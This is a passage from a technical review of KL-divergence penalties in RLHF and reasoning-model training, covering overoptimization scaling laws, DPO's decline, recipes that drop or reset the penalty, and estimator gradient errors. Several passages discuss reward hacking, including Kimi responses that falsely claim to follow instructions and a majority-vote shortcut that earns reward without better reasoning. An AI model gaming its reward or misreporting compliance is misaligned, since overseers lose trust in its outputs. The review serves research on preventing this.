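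*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) replies that stopping at a chosen KL is an implicit form of KL regularization. It adds that the penalized run reached a higher proxy score at the same KL, so it learned a different policy, which might behave differently in new situations even if its gold score is no better. The experiment didn't test how the policies behave in new situations.

Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and later work suggests that the gold score at a given KL depends on how training limits the divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically resetting the reference policy gave a better trade-off between KL and gold reward than using a fixed KL coefficient. Lowering the coefficient in stages also beat keeping it fixed, but by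 less.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model design with open models and flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people. With a single proxy, eliminating overoptimization took a KL coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced the final gold score. This fits the early-stopping account, since a penalty strong enough to prevent any decline can also stop the policy well before its gold score peaks. They also trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds, and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With either rule, a coefficient of 0.01, one-twentieth as large, prevented overoptimization without notably reducing the gold score.

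### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the KL-regularized optimum to express a response's reward as β · ln(π/π_ref), plus a constant for each prompt. It then substitutes this expression into the usual reward-model loss. Training raises the log ratio of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, and a smaller β lets the policy diverge further.

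Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same rise and fall in DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With small values of β, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so repeated examples can't be the cause of the decline.

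The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL. A parabola in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but aren't enough to determine which of the two formulas describes the curve.

DPO never scores newly generated text during training, so the decline needs a different explanation from the one for PPO. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios of two compared responses. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain one comparison favoring the first over the second and one favoring the second over the first. The loss is at its minimum whenever the first two have equal log ratios. Each could have half the probability,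 or both could have almost none, with nearly all of it on the third response, which was never compared with anything. In a toy experiment with a small network and a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL values than the larger ones at the same β and got worse almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy at predicting human preferences had almost no relationship with win rate, so a developer can't use it to find where win rate peaks.

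A looser constraint can sometimes produce a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing policies with an online version of DPO, in which a language model judges pairs of fresh responses. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. Of five β values from 0.1 down to 0.002, the smallest gave the highest gold rating. The stronger penalties had probably stopped the other policies while their gold ratings were still rising. The paper doesn't derive a safe divergence from this result because its surviving KL records are smoothed.

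### How the best budget grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are suitable answers to a given prompt. The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. Two limits then apply to the average gain in gold reward:

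- The budget limits the gain to σ√(2K), however much data there is.
- The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The best of N draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 ln N), which puts the limit at σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The smaller of the two limits applies, so the best budget is around ln(pM) nats, where they are roughly equal. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one gives the policy no more information to use and risks optimizing the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats. Since nobody knows p for real prompts, the formula shows how the budget should grow with the number of comparisons but not its absolute size.

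To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve proportional to √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a curve in ln M, 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. With noisy labels, the ln M curve fit slightly better than the √(ln M) curve. The returns to data therefore diminish very quickly, but for this proxy the two logarithmic fits are too close to identify the exact formula.

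The fits concern the height of the peak and don't directly test whether it occurs at ln(pM) nats. Instead of training policies, Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats, and reweighted the same samples to imitate the KL-regularized optimum. PPO uses more KL for the same gain, so its best budget is probably larger, even if it grows similarly. The theory also predicts a plateau once the data run out, so the fall in the gold score still needs a separate explanation, such as the proxy's errors on unfamiliar text.

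### The same divergence can be harmless or ruinous

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, found that even similar models on the same task can tolerate very different divergences. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses and doesn't use a reference policy. They trained the same three sizes of Pythia as Rafailov and colleagues, on the same summarization task.

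At a low learning rate, the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily from their starting points and trained without collapsing. The 2.8-billion-parameter model reached similar KL values but overoptimized severely. Even at half that learning rate, it failed to beat its starting point at any of six entropy coefficients. The paper concludes that "effective KL budgets are inherently model-dependent."

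Ordinary RLHF with a KL coefficient of 0.05 stayed stable at all three model sizes, even with a learning rate at least ten times as high. Çağatan and Akgün explain that the entropy bonus, unlike a KL penalty, doesn't pull a drifting policy back, because the bonus grows whenever the policy moves to less probable responses. The 1-billion-parameter model did about as well without the bonus, so its stability probably came from the low learning rate.

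Each configuration had only one run, so chance may partly explain the odd failure of the middle size. But other experiments also suggest that the right setting varies between models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) searched six KL coefficients from 0 to 0.2 for two small models under the same gold model, and selected 0.01 for Pythia 1B and 0.1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. In Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing experiments with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320.

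These results seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly affects the peak. But Gao and colleagues kept the proxy fixed while changing the policy, whereas *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used proxies that shared each policy's architecture, so both changed together. The same was probably true of the Pythia models with the entropy bonus. Some of the apparent differences between policies may therefore come from the reward models. A developer who moves to a new base model often retrains the reward model too, and would have to measure the safe divergence again whether the policy or the reward model caused the differences.

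## Which reasoning-model recipes reduced or removed the penalty?

Between 2024 and 2026, most openly documented recipes for large reasoning models either removed the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model or kept it with a very small coefficient. DeepSeek is the main exception among large developers, because its V3.2 recipe still uses the penalty for some kinds of task. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, penalizes movement away from the previous iteration's policy, and sources disagree about whether that counts as a KL penalty.

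### Small coefficients in 2024 and early 2025

*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO in February 2024, used a KL coefficient of 0.04. It trained on math problems, but its reward came from a learned reward model, which made it closer to RLHF than later reasoning recipes are. Tulu 3, released in November 2024, used a program to check answers and a coefficient of 0.05 for its 8-billion-parameter model. Because a correct answer earned 10, this is equivalent to 0.005 for a reward of 1. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, lowered the coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 steps.

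The gradient of the penalty shows how little these coefficients can do in GRPO. *iGRPO* (2026), a later variant that keeps the penalty, derives it for the k3 estimator. With u again standing for π_ref/π at a sampled token, and leaving clipping aside, the update pushes the token's log probability up or down with a weight of

advantage + β · (u − 1).

When the policy makes a token more probable than the reference does, u lies between 0 and 1, and the pull back toward the reference never exceeds β, however much the token's probability has risen. GRPO's advantages are typically about 1 in size, so the pull is at most 4% of a typical advantage when β is 0.04 and 0.1% when β is 0.001.

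The penalty has more influence on changes that don't affect the reward, such as drift in wording, because it pulls in the same direction in every response, while advantages average to zero across a group. It can also be strong for tokens that the policy has made less probable, because u has no upper limit. A token that has become 100 times less probable gets an upward push of 99β, which is about 4 at the *DeepSeekMath* coefficient and 0.1 at R1's.

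### The removals of 2025 and 2026

In *Q&A 3*, Lambert lists three recipes released between March and June 2025 that trained on verifiable rewards with a KL coefficient of zero: Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork-OR1 and Mistral's Magistral. Other work from 2025 also left out the penalty: DAPO, an open recipe released in March; Dr. GRPO, which corrected biases in GRPO's averaging; and the models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3. *BFS-PO* (2026) changes GRPO's objective by removing the KL term and setting different limits on how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability.

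In 2026, developers also removed the penalty from recipes for training agents, which use tools over many steps. GLM-5's developers removed the term "to accelerate RL improvement," according to their February report. TMax, a June recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, also ended with a coefficient of zero. Lambert, who worked on it, reports that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to alternate between reasoning and tool calls, lists a coefficient of 0.0 for a run of up to 1,000 steps.

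Developers reduced or removed the penalty for different reasons: DAPO to allow more exploration in long chains of reasoning, GLM-5 for speed, and TMax for higher reward. When asked why recipes with verifiable rewards so often omit the penalty, Lambert agreed with a student's suggestion that these rewards leave less room for overoptimization than learned ones. He added that the Tulu 3 models had learned math without getting worse at unrelated tasks. But those models were trained with a KL penalty, so their results don't show that a recipe can do without one.

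*DeepTool* prints the GRPO objective with its KL term and gives the formula for estimating the divergence, but only its table of settings shows that the coefficient is zero, which removes the term. A KL term in a paper's equation is therefore weak evidence that the developers used a penalty, and a survey based on the equations would overcount the recipes that keep one.

Final divergences are reported as rarely for reasoning models as for chat models. Measuring them doesn't require the penalty, since a copy of the starting model can still score the sampled responses. Lambert shows the public log of one run without the penalty, which applied GRPO directly to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model with a KL coefficient of zero. Over about a million sampled responses, the reward climbed while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this a healthy shape.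 One run of one small model can't establish what is typical, but it shows that divergence doesn't always keep rising when the objective doesn't penalize it.

### DeepSeek-V3.2 sets the strength by domain

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept the KL term in its objective but varied its strength by domain. It reports that some domains, including mathematics, can do better with a relatively weak penalty or none. Its description of the algorithm doesn't give a coefficient for any domain or say which domains needed a stronger penalty.

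The different penalty strengths may reflect how each type of task was rewarded. Reasoning and agent tasks used rule-based rewards, with additional terms for length and for keeping to one language. General tasks used a generative reward model, which is a language model that grades each response against a rubric written for the prompt. Such a grader can make the same kinds of mistakes as the reward models in RLHF, which would be a reason to use a stronger penalty on general tasks. But DeepSeek doesn't confirm this explanation, and the different strengths could also have come from trial and error.

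DeepSeek trained the final model on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, partly to avoid the forgetting that comes with training on them one after another. A mixed stage like this could apply a KL penalty to some prompts and not others, leaving the policy free to drift from the reference on math prompts while keeping it close on others.

DeepSeek also repaired the penalty itself, because k3 can be wrong on average for samples from a slightly older copy of the policy. The developers multiplied k3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability for the token to the older copy's. With this factor, the weight on a token in the penalty's gradient works out to

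(π/π_old) · ln(π/π_ref).

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.1 under both the reference and the older copy, and the current policy has cut it to 0.001. The original k3 pushes the token back up with a weight of 99β. With the correction, the weight is 0.01 × 4.6 × β, or about 0.05β. DeepSeek reports that the oversized pushes made updates noisy and training unstable. Some of the benefit other developers saw from removing the penalty may therefore have come from removing a noisy estimate of it. Their results with k3 don't necessarily carry over to the corrected version.

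DeepSeek did not publish a coefficient for this recipe, and a published value would not be directly comparable with earlier ones. V3.2's version of GRPO computes the advantage as the reward minus the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation. When one response in 16 is correct, dividing would make that response's advantage about four times as large. Without the division, the same β in this case makes the KL penalty about four times as strong relative to the reward.

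### Do the Kimi models use a KL penalty?

Lambert writes that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) classify the algorithm behind Kimi K1.5 and K2 as regularizing implicitly toward a reference policy, which it repeatedly resets to the most recent policy. Moonshot's own reports show that both descriptions fit the same algorithm and that the disagreement is over what to call a reference.

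In *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), each iteration samples several responses to a problem from the previous policy, π_old. Training then minimizes the average of

(r − r̄ − τ · ln(π/π_old))²,

where r is a response's reward, r̄ is the average reward of the responses to that problem, and τ is a positive constant that the report describes as a regularization parameter for stable learning. The starting model doesn't appear in this formula unless the iteration is the first one. Nor does the word KL appear in the report's account of the algorithm.

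The loss nevertheless comes from a KL-regularized objective. Jiaqi (2025), in *Kimi K1.5 Technical Report*, a set of notes on the mathematics of the earlier model, starts the derivation from an objective whose reference is the current iteration's model. In outline:

1. The goal for one iteration is to maximize E[r] − τ · KL(π‖π_old). This is the usual objective, with the previous policy as the reference and τ as the coefficient.
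2. The optimum has the usual form, π* = π_old · exp(r/τ) / Z.
3. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r − τ · ln Z − τ · ln(π*/π_old) = 0 for every response.
4. The loss squares the left-hand side, so it penalizes any response for which the equation fails. The average reward r̄ stands in for τ · ln Z, which it approximates well when τ is large compared with the spread of the rewards.

For a response that scored 0.5 above average, the loss is zero once ln(π/π_old) reaches 0.5/τ. With τ = 1, the response is then 1.65 times as probable as before, and raising its probability further would increase the loss again. At the next iteration, the new policy becomes π_old, so the measured divergence restarts at zero.

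*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) replaces this loss with a more familiar one, in which each token's probability ratio multiplies r − r̄ and a separate term subtracts τ · (ln(π/π_old))². That term is 2τ times Schulman's k2 estimator, with the previous policy as the reference. Moonshot doesn't use the word KL here either, but the term works as a KL penalty. K2.5's training also zeroes the gradient from tokens whose log ratio falls outside a set interval.

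It is less clear whether K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced in July, kept the squared term. Lambert observes that its report never mentions KL in the reinforcement learning objective, but neither do the two earlier reports, whose objectives contain a penalty described in other terms. According to Lambert's lecture, K3 does have a log-ratio interval like K2.5's.

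### Why the choice of reference matters

A penalty toward the previous policy limits how fast a model changes, while a penalty toward the starting model limits how far it can go. The closed-form optimum makes the difference precise. If every iteration reached its optimum, each would multiply a response's probability by exp(r/τ) and rescale. After T iterations the policy would be proportional to

π_start · exp(T · r/τ),

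which is the optimum for a penalty toward the starting model with a coefficient of τ/T. The restraint on total drift therefore weakens with every iteration, and disappears in the limit.

In the earlier example, a verifier scores a starting model that answers correctly 1% of the time. With τ = 1, the model's accuracy is 2.7% after one iteration, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. With a fixed reference and β = 1, accuracy would stay at 2.7%. Real iterations stop short of their optima, so training takes more of them, but accuracy still rises.

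DeepSeek-R1's schedule lies between the two cases. Its penalty pulls the policy toward a fixed reference model for 400 steps, and then the current policy becomes the new reference. Huang and colleagues group R1 with ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning that also keeps a KL penalty and resets the reference. Neither recipe's penalty ties the final model to the one it started from.

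The two kinds of penalty also serve different purposes. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the distinction when explaining its GRPO baseline, which trains small models from scratch and so has no pretrained model whose skills and fluency need preserving. The baseline instead penalizes divergence from the policy that generated the current batch, with a coefficient of 0.04. This keeps the policy near the data used to compute its advantages, which become unreliable as the policy moves away. Without the penalty, the baseline collapsed on tasks that give a rare reward at the end.

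To limit forgetting, Moonshot instead adds a loss on hand-selected, high-quality examples to K2's training, much as InstructGPT mixed ordinary text into its updates. To counter reward hacking in K2, Moonshot checks for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction and uses rubrics written to rule out known exploits. For K2.5, it counters reward hacking by grading responses under several alternative rubrics.

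These measures matter because some of Kimi's rewards come from models' judgments. K2 judges its own creative writing and open-ended answers by comparing them in pairs, and K2.5 uses generative reward models for general tasks. Moonshot's recipe omits the penalty toward the starting model on these tasks too, even though the usual justification for dropping it, that a verifier can't be misled the way a learned reward can, doesn't apply to them.

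### Recipes that still use a penalty toward a reference policy

Smaller projects often keep the penalty. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) used a coefficient of 0.001 to train an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether mathematical statements are true or corrupted, with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. They considered the coefficient low enough to give the policy substantial freedom, so they tested whether the model had lost general mathematical ability. It scored 65.0% on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, against 69.2% for the original model, a difference within the range of chance. In a pilot run, a model trained with the same recipe on a smaller dataset scored only 40.0%. The penalty was evidently too weak to prevent that loss, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the better result to the larger dataset.

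*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a November study of training on math and code, penalized divergence from the frozen starting model with a KL coefficient of 0.04, the *DeepSeekMath* value. The language-model runs in *Target Policy Optimization* used 0.001 on grade-school math. These projects compare or analyze methods, and most probably adopted a standard setting without searching for the best one. They show that the penalty is still common in research code, but they provide little evidence of what a developer with a large training budget would choose.

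KL divergence is now also used in training large models in a way that is easy to confuse with the penalty. Several developers train specialist models separately and combine them into one "student" through on-policy distillation. The student writes responses, and training reduces its KL divergence from a specialist, the "teacher," at each token. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining two specialists this way, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness and safety. The divergence is the whole objective here, and reducing it moves the student toward a model that reinforcement learning has already changed.

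NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar stage with four teachers. In the second round, the target is a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% a frozen copy of the student, so the student never has to move far at once. This resembles Kimi's penalty more than a traditional one because the frozen copy is a recent version of the student. We can't tell from either kind of distillation whether the teachers themselves were trained with a KL penalty.

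*DeepSeek-V3.2* uses KL divergence in the penalty, in a rule for discarding stale responses, and in a loss that trains part of the model's attention mechanism. A recipe may therefore have no KL penalty even if its report mentions KL divergence. Kimi's reports include a penalty but don't mention KL.

### The recipes side by side

The table covers only penalties in the reinforcement learning stage. A dash means the entry doesn't apply or has no clear published value.

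| Recipe | Date | Coefficient | Penalty pulls toward | Reward | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | Feb 2024 | 0.04 | starting model; reset in an iterative variant | learned reward model | – |
| Tulu 3, 8B | Nov 2024 | 0.05, with a reward of 10 | starting model | verifier | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 0.001 | recent policy, reset every 400 steps | mainly rules | – |
| DAPO | Mar 2025 | 0 | – | verifier | room for long reasoning to explore |
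| Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork-OR1, Magistral | Mar–Jun 2025 | 0 | – | verifier | – |
| ProRL | 2025 | kept | recent policy, with resets | – | – |
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Jul 2025 | τ, no value given | previous policy, every iteration | verifiers and self-critique | stable learning |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Dec 2025 | varies by domain; weak or zero can be best for math | reference policy | rules and a generative reward model | better performance |
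| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Feb 2026 | τ, no value given | previous policy, every iteration | rules and generative reward models | – |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 0 | – | – | faster improvement |
| *DeepTool* | May 2026 | 0 | – | process supervision | – |
| TMax | Jun 2026 | 0 | – | – | higher reward |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | none toward the starting model | – | – | – |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sep 2026 | 0.001 | reference model | rule-based verdict check | – |
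| *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* | Nov 2026 | 0.04 | starting model | – | – |

### How general is the change?

The table contains no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. None of them appears to have published the KL coefficient, reference policy or final divergence for a reasoning model. The coefficients that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022 were for assistants trained on human preferences, so they are a poor guide to how the two companies train on verifiable rewards.

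This is a large gap, because closed laboratories have the strongest models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes closed models as pulling further ahead of open ones. Closed laboratories may have dropped the penalty for the same reasons as the open developers, or kept it because they train one model on many kinds of reward at once. Outsiders can't tell which from the models' behavior alone, because a policy trained with a tiny KL coefficient could end up almost the same as one trained with none.

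Open developers don't disclose everything either. Moonshot leaves the value of τ out of its descriptions of K2 and K2.5, and DeepSeek, which published coefficients for its earlier recipes, gives none in its description of V3.2's algorithm. Without these values, readers can learn the form of the objectives but can't work out the penalty per nat of divergence. Huang and colleagues also find little consensus among leading open recipes on core choices, including which objective to optimize.

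Among open recipes for math and for agents, a KL coefficient of zero is now a normal choice, and strong penalties for moving away from the starting model have become rare. DeepSeek still finds KL penalties useful outside math, and Moonshot kept one but changed what it is measured from, so we can't conclude that reasoning models as a class have abandoned them. Large open recipes do seem to have stopped relying on a fixed starting model to limit total drift. This includes R1 and ProRL, because their reference keeps moving, which lets the policy go as far as training takes it.

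## Do the reasons given for removing the penalty hold up?

Developers and researchers have given four main reasons for removing the KL penalty: a model trained for long reasoning must move far from its starting point, the penalty slows learning or exploration, a reference model uses memory and compute, and a rule-based reward can't be overoptimized the way a learned one can. The claim about learning has the best experimental support, though some of the harm probably came from errors in how training code computes the penalty. The claim about rule-based rewards holds only if the rule accepts only correct answers.

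### Does long reasoning need a large divergence?

Shah and colleagues report that DAPO's developers removed the penalty to let the model explore more and to save memory. The concern about limiting how far the model moves from the reference model is that KL adds up over tokens, so a penalty on the total would count against long reasoning just for its length.

The objection about length is fair when the penalty is subtracted from the reward, as in traditional RLHF. It hardly applies to GRPO, which averages both the reward term and the KL term over the length of the response. Each token gets the same balance of advantage and penalty whether the response has 200 tokens or 10,000. DAPO is a modified GRPO, so length alone was not a good reason to remove the penalty from it.

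Long reasoning also doesn't require a large divergence in principle. Suppose the starting model solves a problem by carefully checking each step in one response out of 1,000. A policy that always does this needs to diverge by only 6.9 nats, however long those responses are. Real training diverges further, because updates also change wording unrelated to success. Even so, the objection is much stronger against the coefficients of early RLHF than against R1's, at which the penalty for 100 nats would be only a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

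A penalty summed over tokens may also influence which part of the response changes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyzes training without an answer key, where a response earns reward if its answer agrees with the majority of the sampled answers. It argues that changing the reasoning incurs a penalty at every step, while changing the final answer incurs one on only a few tokens. For example, shifting 2,000 reasoning tokens by 0.01 nats each adds 20 nats of divergence, but raising an answer's probability from 10% to 100% adds only 2.3. A policy can therefore earn full reward with little penalty by always giving the same answer, without reasoning any better.

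An answer key mostly removes this shortcut, since agreement alone no longer earns reward. It could survive where the policy can memorize the answers to its training questions or guess between two options. This argument is based on how much divergence each route requires, not on measurements of how often policies take the route that requires less.

Developers can also keep a penalty and let the policy move far from the starting model by resetting the reference model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, credit ProRL's resets with solving the performance problem that had led DAPO and others to drop the penalty. They add that the penalty helped ProRL avoid overfitting and stay stable over a long run. The need to move far is therefore a much stronger argument against a strong penalty toward a fixed starting model than against KL penalties in general.

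### Does the penalty slow learning or exploration?

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to do command-line tasks such as debugging programs and processing data. Their main model had 9 billion parameters, and training runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. They attribute the collapses to several causes, including small numerical differences between the software that generates responses and the software that computes updates, tasks that often take more than 20 turns, and overloaded machines. Adding a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the overall reward.

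They left the penalty out and instead stabilized training by computing the model's last layer at higher precision, sampling 32 responses per task, and ignoring tokens whose probabilities differed too much between the two pieces of software.

The paper reports the result in one sentence, without a coefficient or a training curve. The result is about training reward, which a penalty is expected to reduce. Comparing benchmark scores would show whether the penalized model was worse at new tasks. Still, the ablation shows why a developer with other ways to prevent collapse would choose them over a penalty.

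In a larger comparison, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition math with coefficients from 0.05 to 1, and lower coefficients gave higher accuracy. In a separate experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to predict the inputs and outputs of code, and the run without a penalty beat all the runs with a coefficient of 0.1. These experiments are good evidence that a strong penalty reduces accuracy. But the smallest nonzero coefficient is 50 times R1's, so they provide little evidence on whether a penalty as weak as R1's does any harm.

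The penalty is designed to discourage responses that the reference model rarely produces, so it limits exploration in that sense. But it tends to protect the variety of responses the model samples, which is also a kind of exploration.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) gives an example of the protective effect. It rewarded coding models for confidence in their own responses instead of for passing tests. Rewarding confidence tends to make responses short and uniform, and a KL coefficient of 0.005 delayed this collapse but did not prevent it. For two of the four measures of confidence, the paper reports no substantial gain in final accuracy. Confidence is an unusually poor reward, so the delay may be longer or shorter when a verifier provides the reward.

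A developer could also remove the penalty only where it does the most harm. Shah and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud to ignore it at critical tokens, the ones that decide the outcome. This would let the policy explore at those tokens and keep the penalty everywhere else.

A penalty can help a model learn more by preventing the run from collapsing. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on number puzzles, using responses from older copies of the policy, with three levels of delay. Runs without a penalty became unstable, while a coefficient of 0.005 kept training stable with two of the four ways of computing the penalty. The penalty's effect on final reward may therefore depend on whether the run would have collapsed without it.

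### What does a reference model cost?

A penalty for diverging from the starting model requires a frozen copy of that model to score every sampled response. By the usual rule of thumb, a model in training needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, and a frozen copy needs 2. The frozen copy therefore adds about an eighth to the memory needed, or 18 gigabytes for a model with 9 billion parameters. Scoring a response takes about a third of the arithmetic needed to train on it.

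Developers can reduce both the memory and the computation that a reference model needs. A frozen model always gives a response the same scores, so training code can score each response once, store the results, and free the memory before the update. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this with a recent version of the policy as the reference, so only one model has to stay in GPU memory during the update. Generating text also often takes more hardware than training on it. Ivison and colleagues typically used six machines for generation and two for training, so an additional scoring pass would have been a small part of the total computation.

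The savings are a good reason to remove the penalty if it does nothing, but a weak one if it prevents failed runs, since a single TMax run took two to three days on eight machines.

### Did faulty gradients make the penalty look harmful?

Training updates the weights using the gradient of the KL divergence, not its value. An estimator that measures the divergence correctly can still get the gradient wrong, because the divergence is an average over the policy's own samples. Changing the weights changes both the log ratio of each sample and how often the policy produces it. Putting the penalty in the loss captures only the change in the log ratios, because the code treats the samples as fixed, while putting it in the reward captures only the change in sampling.

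Write ∇ for the derivative with respect to the model's weights. The full gradient has both parts:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[∇ln π] + E[ln(π/π_ref) · ∇ln π].

The first part is always zero. It equals the derivative of the sum of all probabilities, and that sum is always one. The correct penalty therefore pushes down the log probability of each sample with a weight of ln(π/π_ref), which is −ln u in Schulman's notation, where u = π_ref/π. Common implementations give these weights:

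- **k1 in the reward:** −ln u, which is correct.
- **k1 in the loss:** 1 for every sample. This averages to no push at all and only adds noise.
- **k2 in the loss:** −ln u, which is correct, because the derivative of ½(ln u)² is −ln u · ∇ln π.
- **k3 in the loss:** 1 − u, because the derivative of u is −u · ∇ln π and the derivative of −ln u is ∇ln π.

Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are equivalent when the samples come from the current policy. Their proof treats a whole response as a single choice, but code that applies k2 token by token leaves out how an early token affects the divergence of later ones.

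GRPO uses k3 in the loss, which is a good approximation only when the policy is close to the reference. A positive weight in this table lowers the token's probability, and a negative one raises it.

| Token's probability under the policy | Correct weight | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the reference's | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 10 times the reference's | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 times the reference's | 0.095 | 0.091 |
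| a tenth of the reference's | −2.3 | −9 |
| a hundredth of the reference's | −4.6 | −99 |

Shah and colleagues show that k3 in the loss follows the gradient of a different divergence at each token, KL(π_ref‖π), which swaps the policy and the reference. This forward KL is large when the policy stops producing something the reference often produces, but it is much less sensitive to how unusual a new behavior is. Suppose a policy shows some behavior half the time. The forward KL's pull on the log odds of that behavior is almost the same whether the reference showed it once in 100 responses or once in a million, while the ordinary KL's pull is three times as strong in the one-in-a-million case. GRPO's penalty is therefore poorly suited to discouraging behavior that was extremely rare in the starting model, which includes many kinds of reward hacking.

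The forward KL does have an advantage when a policy has already collapsed. If a policy declines to answer 99.9% of the time and the reference declines 10% of the time, the ordinary KL hardly pulls the policy back, because its gradient shrinks as the alternatives become rare. The forward KL pulls about 100 times as hard. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) simulated models that lose points for wrong answers and may decline to answer. True KL did not stop the reward from falling, but a surrogate penalty kept it above a floor.

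In practice, the forward KL's stronger pull is hard to use. Almost all of it comes from the rare responses in which the policy does answer, each with a weight of about 900. A batch of 256 responses has a 77% chance of including none of these, so the policy gets almost no correction for several batches and then a very large one.

### Samples from an older policy

Another error arises when the samples come from an older copy of the policy, π_old. An average over the current policy can still be computed from these samples if each one counts in proportion to how much more or less likely it has become:

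E_π[f] = E_π_old[w · f], where w = π/π_old.

This ratio w is called an importance weight. GRPO includes it in the reward term, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it is missing from the KL term. If the current policy has made a token rarer, that token therefore appears too often in the samples, and its penalty counts too much. If the token is also rarer than under the reference, k3 already gives it too much weight, and the missing w makes the error larger.

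Multiplying k3 by w before differentiating fixes both errors for an individual token. Since w also depends on the current policy, the derivative has two parts:

∇(w · k3) = w · k3 · ∇ln π + w · (1 − u) · ∇ln π = −w · ln u · ∇ln π.

The last step works because k3 is u − 1 − ln u, so adding 1 − u leaves −ln u, the correct weight. DeepSeek made this correction in V3.2.

It still isn't exact for a whole response, whose importance weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Shah and colleagues note that this product is very noisy for long responses. If the log ratios of 10,000 tokens vary independently by about 0.02 each, the product typically varies by a factor of seven in either direction. Practical code therefore uses a separate weight for each token, which introduces some error.

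### What happened when researchers corrected the penalty?

Correcting the gradient improved results in Shah and colleagues' experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math for 250 steps and compared k1 in the reward, which has the correct gradient, with k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the correct version scored 6% higher on math and 19% higher on college science questions, in relative terms. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% on math and 4% on science.

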